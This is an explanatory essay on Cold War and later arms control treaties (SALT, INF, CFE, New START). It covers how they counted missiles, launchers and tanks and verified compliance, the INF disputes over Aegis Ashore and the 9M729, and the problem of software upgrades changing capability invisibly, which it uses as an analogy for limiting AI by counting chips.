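# Software updates, treaties that count hardware, and limits on AI capability

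## What arms control treaties count and what they assume

Arms control is cooperation between rival states to limit their weapons, usually in the hope of making war less likely or cheaper to prepare for. Its best-known agreements come from the Cold War and the years just after. The United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range nuclear missiles in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s and gave up a whole class of ground-launched missiles in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. They agreed to cut their long-range forces in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), and Russia and the United States signed a successor, New START, in 2010. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited the tanks, artillery and aircraft of the continent's two military blocs.

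Nearly all of these agreements rested on counting objects. Software complicates this because an update can change what a missile or an aircraft does without changing its shape or number. Limiting the most capable AI models presents a similar problem. An inspector could count the chips that train and run a model, but the model can improve without any change to the chips. The older treaties are the longest record of states trying to limit a capability by counting the hardware that provides it.

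### Why negotiators chose large objects

A treaty can limit how many weapons a state has or what properties they have. *The Foundations of Arms Control* (Daase and Kuhn 2025), a course text from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, uses New START as its example of a limit on quantity. New START allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers, deployed or not. The text's example of a limit on quality is the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles of certain ranges. In practice the two kinds overlap, because even a limit on range has to apply to some object that the other side can find.

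Cold War negotiators chose to count missiles, submarines and bombers largely because they could see them. *Deter and Downsize* (Anderson and McDonald, 2017) describes two governments that did not trust each other and wanted enough transparency to catch serious cheating without giving away secrets that would leave them less safe. By the late 1960s both had satellites that could find and track large weapons in the field. Images from CORONA, the first American spy satellite programme, showed submarines, aircraft and tanks but few technical details about them, according to The Space Review. A treaty that relied on such images more or less had to count large weapons.

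Missile silos and submarines also take years to build, so a satellite passes over the site many times before the work is finished. Warheads are small and sit indoors, and Anderson and McDonald point out that no nuclear treaty between the two countries ever required either one to count or reduce its total warhead stockpile.

Large objects are also easy to write into law. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical survey from the Center for a New American Security, found that states keep most reliably to agreements with a simple, clear line. The nuclear treaties are partial exceptions because their rules are long and intricate, but only two parties had to agree to them and they applied in peacetime. The survey also notes that treaties often limited a stand-in for what governments feared. With many missiles, governments worried about the nuclear warhead, but several treaties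 restricted whole classes of missile whatever they carried, because a ban on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to check.

### Counting and checking

Once the parties have chosen an object to limit, they need a counting rule, which settles which objects count toward the limit and how much each one counts. A missile can carry several warheads, so counting each missile as one unit doesn't work, and satellites can't see how many warheads are inside. Anderson and McDonald explain that Cold War negotiators used attribution, which assigned each type of missile or bomber a default number of weapons, equal to the most it could deliver, without checking what it actually carried. The two sides did not begin to declare the actual number of warheads on each ballistic missile, and let inspectors check that number on particular missiles, until New START.

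A type rule counts every item of a type as having any feature that one item of that type has been shown to have. SALT II, which the American and Soviet presidents signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, relied heavily on such rules. Its text, in the National Academies' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, applies one to missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which are warheads that one missile releases toward separate targets. If either side had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more of them, every missile of that type counted as a MIRV missile, even if the type had also flown with a single warhead. The same rule applied to launchers, except those used for tests and training. The Soviet Union also agreed to count every intercontinental missile launcher in its Derazhnya and Pervomaysk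 missile fields toward the MIRV limit.

A type rule is useful because the other side needs to see the capability only once. Flight tests are hard to hide, and after one successful test the count no longer depends on what is inside any particular silo. The rule also overcounts, so SALT II allowed an exception for aircraft. An aircraft of a heavy bomber type was not counted if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union agreed to give 31 tanker aircraft such features within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

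Verification is how one state judges whether another is keeping to these rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) separates collecting data from judging what the data mean, and treats that judgement as political because the evidence almost always leaves something unclear. The data come from national technical means and on-site inspection. National technical means are a state's own monitoring tools, such as photographic satellites, radars and electronic listening, which it operates from outside the other country and would run with or without a treaty. On-site inspection covers visits by foreign teams, observation posts outside chosen factories and sensors nearby, and happens only when a treaty provides for it. In New START's first eleven months, American teams carried out 16 inspections in Russia, Russian teams carried out 17 in the United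 States, and the two governments exchanged more than 1,700 notifications.

None of this produces certainty. The American standard, as the Congressional Research Service gives it, has been that a treaty is effectively verifiable if the United States can detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. Behind that standard lies the fear of breakout, a rapid move from apparent compliance to a capability the treaty was meant to prevent. It can be put as a comparison of times:

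time to detect + time to respond < time to break out

If a state needs four years to build a forbidden missile force, and its rival needs one year to notice and two to respond, the treaty is tolerably safe even though cheating is possible. If building the force takes only a month, the same satellites and inspectors are close to useless. Software is troublesome mainly because it can shorten the time a state needs to break out of a treaty. CNAS observes that when code is what separates a permitted capability from a forbidden one, a state could update the code after the inspectors leave, and that updating a whole force would be far easier than building more missiles.

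### Number times quality

A very simple model helps in thinking about what a cap on numbers achieves. Let N be the number of items a state has and q the capability of each one. Then the total capability is

C = N × q

A treaty that caps N limits C only if q is bounded, or if q changes slowly and visibly enough for the other side to react.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has 100 single-warhead missiles, each aimed at a different enemy silo with a 30 per cent chance of destroying it. The state can expect to destroy 30 silos. A treaty then cuts the force to 80 missiles, which lowers the expected number to 24. Later, engineers load better guidance software that raises each missile's chance to 60 per cent, and the state can expect to destroy 48 silos with the same 80 missiles. It has a fifth fewer missiles than before the treaty, but its ability to destroy silos, which is what worried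 its rival, has grown by 60 per cent. Satellite pictures of its own missile sites still show 80 silos. To bring the expected number back to 24, the treaty would have had to cap the force at 40 missiles.

The speed of the change matters. If accuracy had instead improved slowly, with q growing by 3 per cent a year, the total after ten years would be about 32, and competent negotiators could have foreseen that rise and allowed for it when they chose the cap.

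In the example, the cap on missile numbers also limits how many silos can be destroyed. A missile with one warhead can destroy at most one silo, so 80 missiles can destroy at most 80, however good the software gets. But if each missile carried three warheads, the limit would rise to 240. Something similar happened around SALT I, the first agreement from the talks. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* records that the United States had held its force at 1,054 land-based and 656 submarine-launched missiles since 1967, while a vigorous programme of fitting MIRVs gave it a lead in warheads.

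Attribution and the type rule are both ways to handle q. Attribution sets q at its maximum, so a later improvement up to that maximum doesn't change the count. A type rule sets q for the whole type at the best that anyone has seen from one member. Both work well for properties that have a physical ceiling or show up in a test, but much less well for a property such as accuracy, which has no obvious maximum short of perfection. None of the SALT II counting rules described above took accuracy into account.

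The model is only a rough guide. Capability includes range, accuracy, reliability and the kinds of mission a weapon can perform, and a change may improve one without affecting the others. The capabilities of individual weapons also do not simply add up. If two missiles each have a 60 per cent chance of destroying the same silo, together they have an 84 per cent chance, so the second adds less than the first. Software that lets weapons share information could have the opposite effect, making a group more capable than the sum of its members. For most purposes, though, it is enough to ask how N and q have changed and who could have seen the changes.

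### Four changes that leave the outside alone

Software is only one way q can change invisibly. CNAS notes that a "smart" bomb or missile may look exactly like a "dumb" one of the same type. A hypothetical cruise missile, for example, could keep the same casing, engine and launcher while q changes.

A missile's owner might load new software, such as a program that recognises a target from a camera image, where the old one steered the missile to a set of coordinates. The owner might instead keep the program and load new data, such as terrain maps of a region the missile could not previously cross. A technician might open the casing and fit a hidden part, perhaps a better gyroscope. Or the missile might already be capable of more than its software allows. If the tank holds fuel for 900 kilometres and the program shuts the engine down at 500, someone need only remove that restriction to extend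 the missile's range.

These changes differ in how fast they can happen and what traces they leave. A new gyroscope has to come from a factory and go into each missile by hand, so converting a force of several hundred takes time, and an inspector who could open a few casings might find one. New software and data can spread much faster. Militarily important new software will often need testing, which other states may be able to watch, though new data may need less. Removing a restriction is probably the worst case for breakout, because the hardware is already in place and the owner may have tested the full capability years before.

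This is also the case that a well-drafted counting rule can handle best. SALT II defined a cruise missile's range as the greatest distance it could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel. If one missile could fly more than 600 kilometres, every missile of its type was treated as exceeding that range. On the natural reading, the rule based range on fuel capacity, which software cannot increase, so the imaginary missile would have counted as a 900-kilometre weapon from the start, and deleting the restriction would have gained its owner nothing under the treaty.

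Many treaties permitted modernisation on purpose, so an uncounted improvement does not always mean that a treaty has failed. SALT II committed both sides to restraint in developing new types of weapon, but let each introduce one new type of light intercontinental missile. It also left the Soviet Union free to keep improving the Tupolev-142, a relative of a heavy bomber, in its role as a submarine-hunting aircraft. States seem unlikely to give up the right to replace ageing equipment, particularly where nobody could check that they had kept the promise.

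An improvement that a treaty allows can still upset the balance its limits were meant to protect. An official Department of Defense history describes how Soviet missiles that fell under the SALT I limits were later modernised with greater accuracy and MIRVs, and became a real threat to the American Minuteman missile force. Whether that counts against SALT I depends on what one thinks the treaty was for, since it capped launchers as intended but did little to limit the danger to Minuteman.

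### Where the treaties stand

None of the main treaties discussed here now binds Russia and the United States. The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019, when the American withdrawal took effect after each government had spent years accusing the other of violations. Russia stopped implementing the CFE Treaty in 2007, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* gives that year as the treaty's end. Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, and the NATO states in the treaty responded by suspending their own participation.

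New START expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) noted that the United States and Russia had no bilateral limit on long-range nuclear arms for the first time in decades, and mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. President Putin had offered to keep respecting the central limits while the two sides worked out a new framework, but President Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported from Moscow that Washington had refused to hold a dialogue under current conditions.

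No successor treaty is being negotiated. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) found no time frame in their declaration and no mention of talks on an arms reduction treaty. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps toward limits on arsenals. The American government wants China in any new agreement, but China has less reason to accept limits because its arsenal is much smaller. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) gives figures of a little over 600 warheads for China and more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

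The inspections ended with the treaties that provided for them. Satellites and radars remain, and they work best for counting large objects and observing their outward appearance. The Arms Control Association has proposed that the nuclear powers meanwhile freeze the size of their forces and pledge not to add warheads to the missiles and bombers they already have. The warhead pledge would limit one part of q, though not accuracy. Without inspectors, it would be much harder to verify than the freeze.

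## The INF Treaty's rules for missiles and launchers

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and never to build more. The ban covered both nuclear and conventional missiles, but not those launched from ships or aircraft. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the deadline of 1 June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

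The two governments could keep the guidance systems from the missiles they destroyed and reuse them in other weapons. In effect, the negotiators treated the body of the missile as the weapon. A cruise missile airframe counted as a complete missile, with or without electronics.

The INF Treaty also needed rules for missiles that did not exist yet. Most of these rules are in Article VII. The Federation of American Scientists keeps the treaty's text online.

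### Two ways to measure range

A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first minutes of flight and coasts the rest of the way on a high arc. A cruise missile flies like a small pilotless aeroplane, under engine power until it reaches the target. Paragraph 4 of Article VII defined range differently for each type. A new ballistic missile's range was the longest distance to which its owner had tested it. A new cruise missile's range was the distance it could cover in its "standard design mode" before its fuel ran out, even if it had never flown that far. SALT II had used the same rule for cruise missiles.

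The Congressional Research Service attributes the difference to how ballistic and cruise missiles fly. A ballistic missile follows a predictable path, so its range in a test is fairly easy to measure. A cruise missile can turn or come down early, so one flight shows little about its maximum range. An analyst also has to estimate its weight and fuel capacity.

The imaginary cruise missile described earlier, with fuel for 900 kilometres and software that stopped it at 500, would have fallen under the ban. A similar ballistic missile could have escaped it. Suppose its engines could carry it 900 kilometres, but its software cut them off early and it had never flown beyond 480. Its treaty range would have been 480 kilometres, so it would have been legal. Even if the owner had deleted the restriction from every missile in the force, the treaty range would have stayed at 480 kilometres until one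 flew further.

Negotiators could probably accept this because few armies would trust a missile that had never flown its full distance. But an owner can learn a good deal without a long flight, because a missile on a lofted trajectory, which is steeper and higher than usual, can burn all its fuel and still land near its launch site. Designers can also keep a missile's range just under the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, notes that the American Precision Strike Missile was originally designed to fly at most 499 kilometres. The United States tested it beyond that distance in October 2021, two years after the treaty ended.

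The cruise missile rule also has weaknesses. A missile's range on a given load of fuel depends partly on its altitude and path, which are set by software. If the owner insists that flying low is the standard design mode, software that makes the missile fly higher and burn less fuel could extend its real range somewhat beyond the treaty range. A more serious problem is that satellites cannot measure how much fuel a missile holds. The cruise missile rule describes the danger better than the ballistic missile rule but is harder to check.

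The ballistic rule also had a gap at the top of the range band. In 1988 American senators asked whether the Soviet Union could test a new missile once beyond 5,500 kilometres, so that it counted as intercontinental, and then develop it for targets in Europe. Maynard Glitman, who had led the American negotiators, conceded that it could. The State Department later narrowed the answer, saying that a missile that flew a long distance with one payload and then shorter distances with a different one might count as a new type, but it did not say whether the Soviet Union agreed.

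Russia's RS-26 missile raised this question in practice. It flew about 5,800 kilometres in May 2012, then about 2,050 kilometres in each of two later tests. Some analysts outside government called the shorter flights a violation, but the United States never did.

At the same hearings, a senator asked Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense, whether the Soviet Union could still hit Europe with other weapons. Carlucci replied that it could retarget its long-range missiles "with some disruption to their programming", and that nothing in the treaty prevented it. The American government thus publicly acknowledged before ratification that, with new targeting data, permitted missiles could hit the banned missiles' targets. It accepted this, presumably because the long-range missiles fell under other negotiations and because inspectors could not have checked their targets.

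### One missile or launcher for the whole type

Article VII of the INF Treaty repeats the type rules described earlier for SALT II. Under paragraph 2, if a ground-launched missile was an intermediate-range missile, all missiles of its type counted as intermediate-range missiles. Under paragraph 7, if a launcher had been tested for firing a ground-launched missile, all launchers of its type counted as tested for firing such missiles. Under paragraph 8, if a launcher had contained or fired a particular type of ground-launched missile, all launchers of its type counted as launchers for that type of missile.

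These rules stopped a state from arguing for exemptions for individual items. For example, it could not load different software into half of its launchers, call them harmless and keep them. But a launcher that could have fired a banned missile stayed outside the rules if it had never held or fired one, much like the ballistic missile with untested range. Article VII also did not define what makes two launchers the same type, which became important later.

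The article also made exceptions. Paragraph 3 exempted missiles that a state had developed and tested solely to intercept objects "not located on the surface of the earth". Without this exemption, the treaty could have covered defensive missiles whose range fell within the banned limits. Paragraph 11 let each side test naval and air-launched missiles on land, provided the launcher was fixed, was used only for tests, and looked different from launchers for ground-based missiles. Paragraph 12 allowed rockets built from existing stages for research.

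Russia later accused the United States of abusing some of these provisions. It objected to target rockets for missile defence tests, some of which flew about 1,000 kilometres on engines from retired Minuteman II missiles. The United States replied that these were research boosters and had never carried a warhead. Russia also argued that armed drones fit the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, which is an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift. The United States answered that drones, unlike missiles, come back. That distinction seems sensible, but the treaty's definition did not include it.

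### Why a ban is easier to check than a ceiling

Suppose a treaty allows 100 missiles and the owner secretly builds 20 more. An inspector who comes across one of the extra missiles learns almost nothing, because it looks like the 100 legal ones. To prove a violation, the other side must account for at least 101 missiles at about the same time. Under a ban, one confirmed sighting is enough. If the other side has a 5 per cent chance each year of spotting any given hidden missile, its chance of spotting at least one of the 20 is

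1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

After two years the chance is about 87 per cent. This assumes the owner scatters the missiles. If they all sit in one tunnel, the other side will find either all or none, and the chance is much lower.

A ban also ends the production, crew training and test flights that remain legal under a ceiling and could hide cheating. The INF Treaty prohibited production and flight tests, closed the bases, and let each side keep a permanent watch outside one missile assembly plant in the other country. Inspections continued until May 2001, ten years after the last eliminations.

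A ban also deals with software improvements better than a ceiling does. In the simple model C = N × q, a ceiling leaves N missiles for engineers to improve, but a ban sets N to zero, so better software cannot increase C.

These advantages applied only within the ban, and the treaty's two most bitter disputes arose at its boundary. The same cruise missile was illegal on a truck but legal on a ship, and the same launcher could hold either a permitted interceptor or a prohibited cruise missile.

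### Aegis Ashore and the Mk 41 launcher

Aegis Ashore is a land version of the missile defence system on American warships. A site at Deveselu in Romania became operational in May 2016, and the United States planned another at Redzikowo in Poland. Each site was to hold 24 SM-3 interceptors, according to the Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty*. The interceptors sit in a Mk 41, a block of upright cells. American ships use the Mk 41 for several kinds of missile, including the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that can fly far more than 500 kilometres. The US Missile Defense Agency's fact sheet *Aegis Ashore* lists the launching system, radar, computer processors and displays among the elements similar to those on new destroyers.

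Russia argued that the Mk 41 became a launcher for banned missiles as soon as the United States put it on land. In October 2015 Mikhail Ulyanov, a senior arms control official in the Russian Foreign Ministry, said that the Romanian site would be "a massive breach of the INF Treaty".

The United States gave both a technical and a legal answer. On the technical side, it said that Aegis Ashore, the land version, could not fire a Tomahawk. Brian McKeon, a Pentagon official, acknowledged that Aegis Ashore "may look a lot like the system on a cruiser", but said it lacked essential elements for launching a land-attack missile. In December 2017 the State Department listed the missing elements as "the software, fire control hardware, support equipment, and other infrastructure".

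The items on that list differ greatly in how much they would slow a breakout. If the software was the only real obstacle, the site could have changed roles very quickly. If the hardware mattered as much as the State Department implied, the change would have taken longer and an inspector might have found signs of it. The American government never published enough for outsiders to judge. *Is Russia Solely to Blame for Violations of the INF Treaty?*, in The Nation, is one of the critiques that describe the modifications as relatively simple.

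The legal answer depended on how the missile and launcher had been tested, not on the electronics. As Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* reported, the State Department relied on paragraph 3 for the SM-3, because the United States had developed and tested it solely as an interceptor. Paragraph 7 applied to launchers that had been tested with a ground-launched missile, and nobody had fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 on land. The many Tomahawks fired from ships did not count because they were sea-launched missiles.

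On the treaty's text, the United States had the stronger argument. The Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained*, which is otherwise critical of American policy, agrees that Russia's case did not hold up legally. The Congressional Research Service reaches the same conclusion but calls the definitions somewhat circular, because a missile was ground-launched if it came from a ground launcher, and a launcher was a ground launcher if it had fired a ground-launched missile. It also points out that earlier treaties, unlike the INF Treaty, required functionally related observable differences between similar systems with different purposes. SALT II's negotiators would probably have asked for a feature on the Romanian launcher that prevented it from firing Tomahawks.

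### The test of August 2019

On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on San Nicolas Island, California. The missile flew more than 500 kilometres. According to the Federation of American Scientists, both the missile and the launcher already existed, and the Pentagon had apparently bolted the launcher to a semi-trailer. The Federation argues that the speed of the test does not prove the United States had secretly violated the treaty earlier, because the engineering was not difficult.

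The Pentagon confirmed that the launcher was a Mk 41 but said that the system it had tested was not Aegis Ashore. PBS's *Putin says U.S. missile test warrants a response* quotes President Putin as saying that firing such missiles from Romania and Poland "only requires software tweaks". He doubted that Washington would tell even its European partners which software it was using. A few days later he called the violation "self-evident", The Independent reported.

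The test showed that a Mk 41 on land can fire a Tomahawk when it has the right equipment, which hardly anyone had doubted. This was less than Putin said it proved, because the test did not show that the Romanian launcher had that equipment. But it weakened the American position in practice, because it suggested that a government could supply the missing parts without much difficulty if it wanted to.

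If the test had taken place two months earlier, it would have broken the treaty. The exemption for naval missiles would not have applied, because the Pentagon was testing a ground-based weapon. Paragraph 7 would then have applied to every launcher of the same type. Russia would have said this included the launcher in Romania, and the United States would have replied that the Romanian launcher was a different type. Without a definition of a launcher type, the dispute could have lasted a long time.

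Physical constraints limited some of the danger, regardless of the software. With one missile per cell, the sites in Romania and Poland could have held 48 Tomahawks in total, but only by giving up all their interceptors. Someone would also have had to bring those missiles in and load them. Meanwhile, American ships could legally carry Tomahawks into European waters.

### Offers to inspect

Both governments proposed ways to inspect the disputed missile and launchers, but never at the same time and on the same terms. In Geneva on 15 January 2019, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, Russian diplomats offered to display the 9M729 cruise missile and demonstrate that it could not reach banned ranges. In return, the United States would demonstrate that the launchers in Romania could not be converted for cruise missiles. The Americans refused and demanded that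 Russia destroy the missile.

Putin tried again in October 2020, after the treaty had ended, by proposing mutual checks on Aegis Ashore and on Russian military facilities in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. The checks would cover the Mk 41 launchers on one side and 9M729 missiles on the other (Russian Embassy in Slovenia, 2020). TWZ's *Putin Says He'll Limit Cruise Missile Deployments* adds that the United States had earlier offered Russia visits to the Aegis Ashore sites, but Moscow had declined.

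In early 2022 the United States offered to discuss "a transparency mechanism" to confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the two sites, according to a leaked American paper described by The Independent. In return, the United States wanted similar access to two Russian missile bases of its choosing. The Polish research institute PISM (2022) thought the mechanism would probably mean inspections. Russia invaded Ukraine that February, and the United States withdrew from the talks.

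A visit could have settled some of this. An inspector could have looked into all 24 cells and seen whether they held Tomahawks that day, and repeated visits at short notice would have made it risky to bring any in. Inspectors might also have checked that the fire control hardware was missing. The Russian proposal of 2019 would have required much more, because showing that a launcher cannot be converted means ruling out every future change to its electronics and code. For a treaty, it might have been enough to know that the cells held no Tomahawks and that converting them would take weeks. A later section considers whether inspecting the code could have helped.

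### The 9M729

The other dispute concerned a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The United States first publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile in July 2014, but did not release the missile's Russian name until late 2017. Daniel Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, explained the accusation in a November 2018 press statement, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*.

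According to Coats, Russia first flew the missile "well over 500 kilometers" from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Under paragraph 11, a long flight from a fixed launcher was legal if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. A short flight from a mobile launcher was legal if the missile had a short range. Either series of tests could have had an innocent explanation on its own, but together they gave Russia a long-range missile that could be launched from a truck.

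The exemption therefore depended on the owner's intent, which satellite images cannot show. This slowed the American assessment of a new Russian cruise missile. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's senior arms control official, told Congress in 2015 that the United States knew by 2008 that Russia was testing the missile. It learned only later in the series of tests that the missile was for use on land.

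Russia at first denied that the missile existed. After the United States released the missile's name, Russia said that it existed and was legal. Sergey Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said in November 2018 that the 9M729 had flown to its maximum range in September 2017 and covered less than 480 kilometres.

A flight of 480 kilometres would have been a good defence if the missile had been ballistic. *Russia insists it is in compliance* (2018), from the analyst Pavel Podvig's website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, points out that a cruise missile was judged by how far it could fly, whatever distance it had flown in tests. Ryabkov seems to have known this, because he also mentioned an American suggestion that Russia had flown the missile without full tanks. Russia replied that the design of the fuel system ruled this out.

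In January 2019 the Russian military showed the 9M729's launch container and launcher at a briefing in Moscow. Officers said the missile was 0.53 metres longer than the 9M728, an older, legal missile. They said the two had virtually identical fuel tanks and engines, and that the extra length held a larger warhead and a different guidance system. They put the new missile's range at 480 kilometres and the old one's at 490. They also said that every surface-to-surface missile tested at the site between 2008 and 2014 had stayed under the treaty's range limit.

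American officials stayed away from the Russian briefing, arguing that a stationary container could not show how far the missile inside could fly. They were right, but Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019) argues that the briefing made specific claims that the United States should have answered. If the missile had flown a long distance from the fixed launcher, Washington could have said plainly that Russia's statement about the tests was false. Podvig thought that the American evidence was not particularly strong and that the violation, if there was one, was too small to justify ending the treaty.

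A better inspection would have given engineers access to missiles chosen at random from an operational unit. They could then have measured the fuel tanks and estimated the range from them, as the treaty's definition required. Russia did not offer this access, and the United States did not ask for it. Andrea Thompson, the State Department official at the Geneva meeting, said that inspecting the missile would not let the United States confirm its range.

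The war in Ukraine later supplied stronger evidence. According to The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025), a senior Ukrainian official said Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since 21 August 2025, and analysts reviewed images of debris marked with that name. The Star's *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) quotes a military source who said one of the missiles flew more than 1,200 kilometres on 5 October.

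That is two and a half times the maximum range Russia gave in 2018. The figure comes from a country at war with Russia, and Russia might have enlarged the missile after the treaty ended. But the simpler explanation is that the missile could always fly this far. If so, the United States was right about the violation, even if it explained its case poorly.

### Software, a new missile or politics

Software played little part in the 9M729 case. Russia developed a new missile, tested it for years at a site that American intelligence was watching, and then built it in quantity. Even if the 480-kilometre figure had come from a restriction in the code, the missile would have been illegal, because such restrictions did not count under the cruise missile rule. The ordinary methods of arms control also gave the Americans time, since they raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and Russia did not field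 the missile until December 2016.

In terms of the breakout comparison, detection was slow but still came before deployment. The response failed. Diplomats met in the treaty's commission in 2016 and 2017 without result, and the military and economic pressure that the United States announced in December 2017 did not change Russian policy.

By then neither government was much attached to the treaty. Russian officials had complained since at least 2007 that China, Iran, Pakistan and others could have missiles that Russia could not. When President Trump announced the withdrawal in October 2018, he also cited China's absence from the treaty, along with Russia's violation. James Mattis, his first defence secretary, had said in early 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". If the two governments had badly wanted to keep the treaty, the United States might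 have spent longer on the Geneva proposal, and Russia could have opened the missile to proper inspection years earlier.

The new missile started the crisis, and politics probably decided how it ended. Software mattered mainly in the argument about Aegis Ashore, where Moscow had a complaint that Washington could not answer by pointing to anything visible. Even a full answer probably would not have satisfied Moscow. The Federation of American Scientists suspects that Putin objected to having missile defences in Europe at all, and that more openness about the launchers would not have been enough.

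### Typhon and the end of Russia's moratorium

After the treaty ended, Putin promised not to deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO governments dismissed the promise because they believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. On 4 August 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry withdrew it. In a statement quoted by The Hill, it said the conditions for the moratorium had "ceased to exist" because American missiles were arriving in Europe and the Asia-Pacific.

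The ministry's main example was Typhon, a US Army launcher that went to the Philippines in 2024 and took part in exercises in Australia in July 2025. Liang describes it as a variant of the Mk 41 with supporting ground equipment, built to fire the Tomahawk. The US Navy has a related launcher, the Mk 70, which is a Mk 41 in a container. The US Army can now openly own the kind of ground launcher that Russia had accused the United States of hiding in Romania.

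The Russian statement also invoked the defunct treaty's type rule. The United States had tested the Precision Strike Missile from HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, and the ministry said that one such test would have brought every HIMARS under the treaty's ban. This reading of paragraph 7 looks sound if the missile's range was over 500 kilometres. It also shows how much a type rule can restrict a state with a popular multipurpose launcher, because one test would have outlawed even launchers whose crews only ever fired short-range rockets.

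Typhon has since spread further. In July 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz announced that Germany would buy Tomahawks and station them on its own soil (Hürriyet Daily News, *US approves sale of Tomahawk missiles to Germany*). Hoffmann (2026), in *Germany's Tomahawk Procurement*, estimates that Germany is buying about 400 and the last may not arrive until 2035. In September, Russia demanded that Japan remove the Typhon launchers on Kyushu, but they were due to go into storage at an American facility in Japan instead (The Insider, *Russia demands removal of U.S. Typhon missile systems from Japan*, 2026).

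An army that has a launcher may not be able to use it at short notice. A US Army battalion fired a Tomahawk from a Typhon in California on 28 September 2026, after five weeks of preparation with specialists from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. InternetUA's *3 батареї Typhon за 4 роки провели лише 5 пусків* (2026) reports only five launches in four years. Test shots need more preparation than shots in war, so the five weeks are weak evidence of how fast Aegis Ashore could have changed roles. Still, the long preparation suggests that the change would have taken more than "software tweaks".

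Moving a launcher takes much less time. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Russland kritiserer utplassering av amerikansk missilsystem i Trøndelag* reported that allied forces flew a launcher into Norway during an exercise around the end of August 2026 and flew it out a couple of hours later. The launcher can reportedly fire Tomahawks. A Norwegian military spokesperson said the purpose was to show how quickly such a system could arrive anywhere in the world.

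## The CFE Treaty's rules for tanks, aircraft and helicopters

The CFE Treaty set ceilings on weapons that every army in Europe would go on using, whereas the INF Treaty was a ban. Twenty-two states signed the CFE Treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990, in two groups: the sixteen members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. It covered the land between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Both groups had the same ceilings in five categories of weapons, and no single state could hold more than about a third of the total for both groups.

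| Category | Ceiling for each group | Ceiling for one state |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The treaty's preamble gives its purpose as a stable balance of forces at lower levels, without the disparities and the capacity for surprise attack that had worried both sides. President Bush sent the treaty to the Senate with a long legal analysis, which follows the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991). According to that analysis, the one-state ceiling was expected to affect only the Soviet Union.

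### From gun calibre to fire control

The treaty describes a battle tank in general terms as a self-propelled armoured fighting vehicle with heavy firepower, good cross-country mobility and a high level of protection, whose main job is not to carry troops. More specifically, a tank runs on tracks, weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen, and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres calibre that can turn through a full circle. Unladen weight excludes fuel, ammunition, crew and removable reactive armour, presumably so that nobody could bring a vehicle below 16.5 tonnes by removing something before an inspection.

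None of these figures measures how well the tank shoots. The general description does refer to what a tank can do, and according to the American analysis, that description takes precedence over the figures. If a state built a vehicle that did a tank's job with a smaller but more capable gun, the parties could change the figures to include it. They would have to do so in the Joint Consultative Group, the treaty's standing committee, which decided by consensus, so the state that built the vehicle could block the change.

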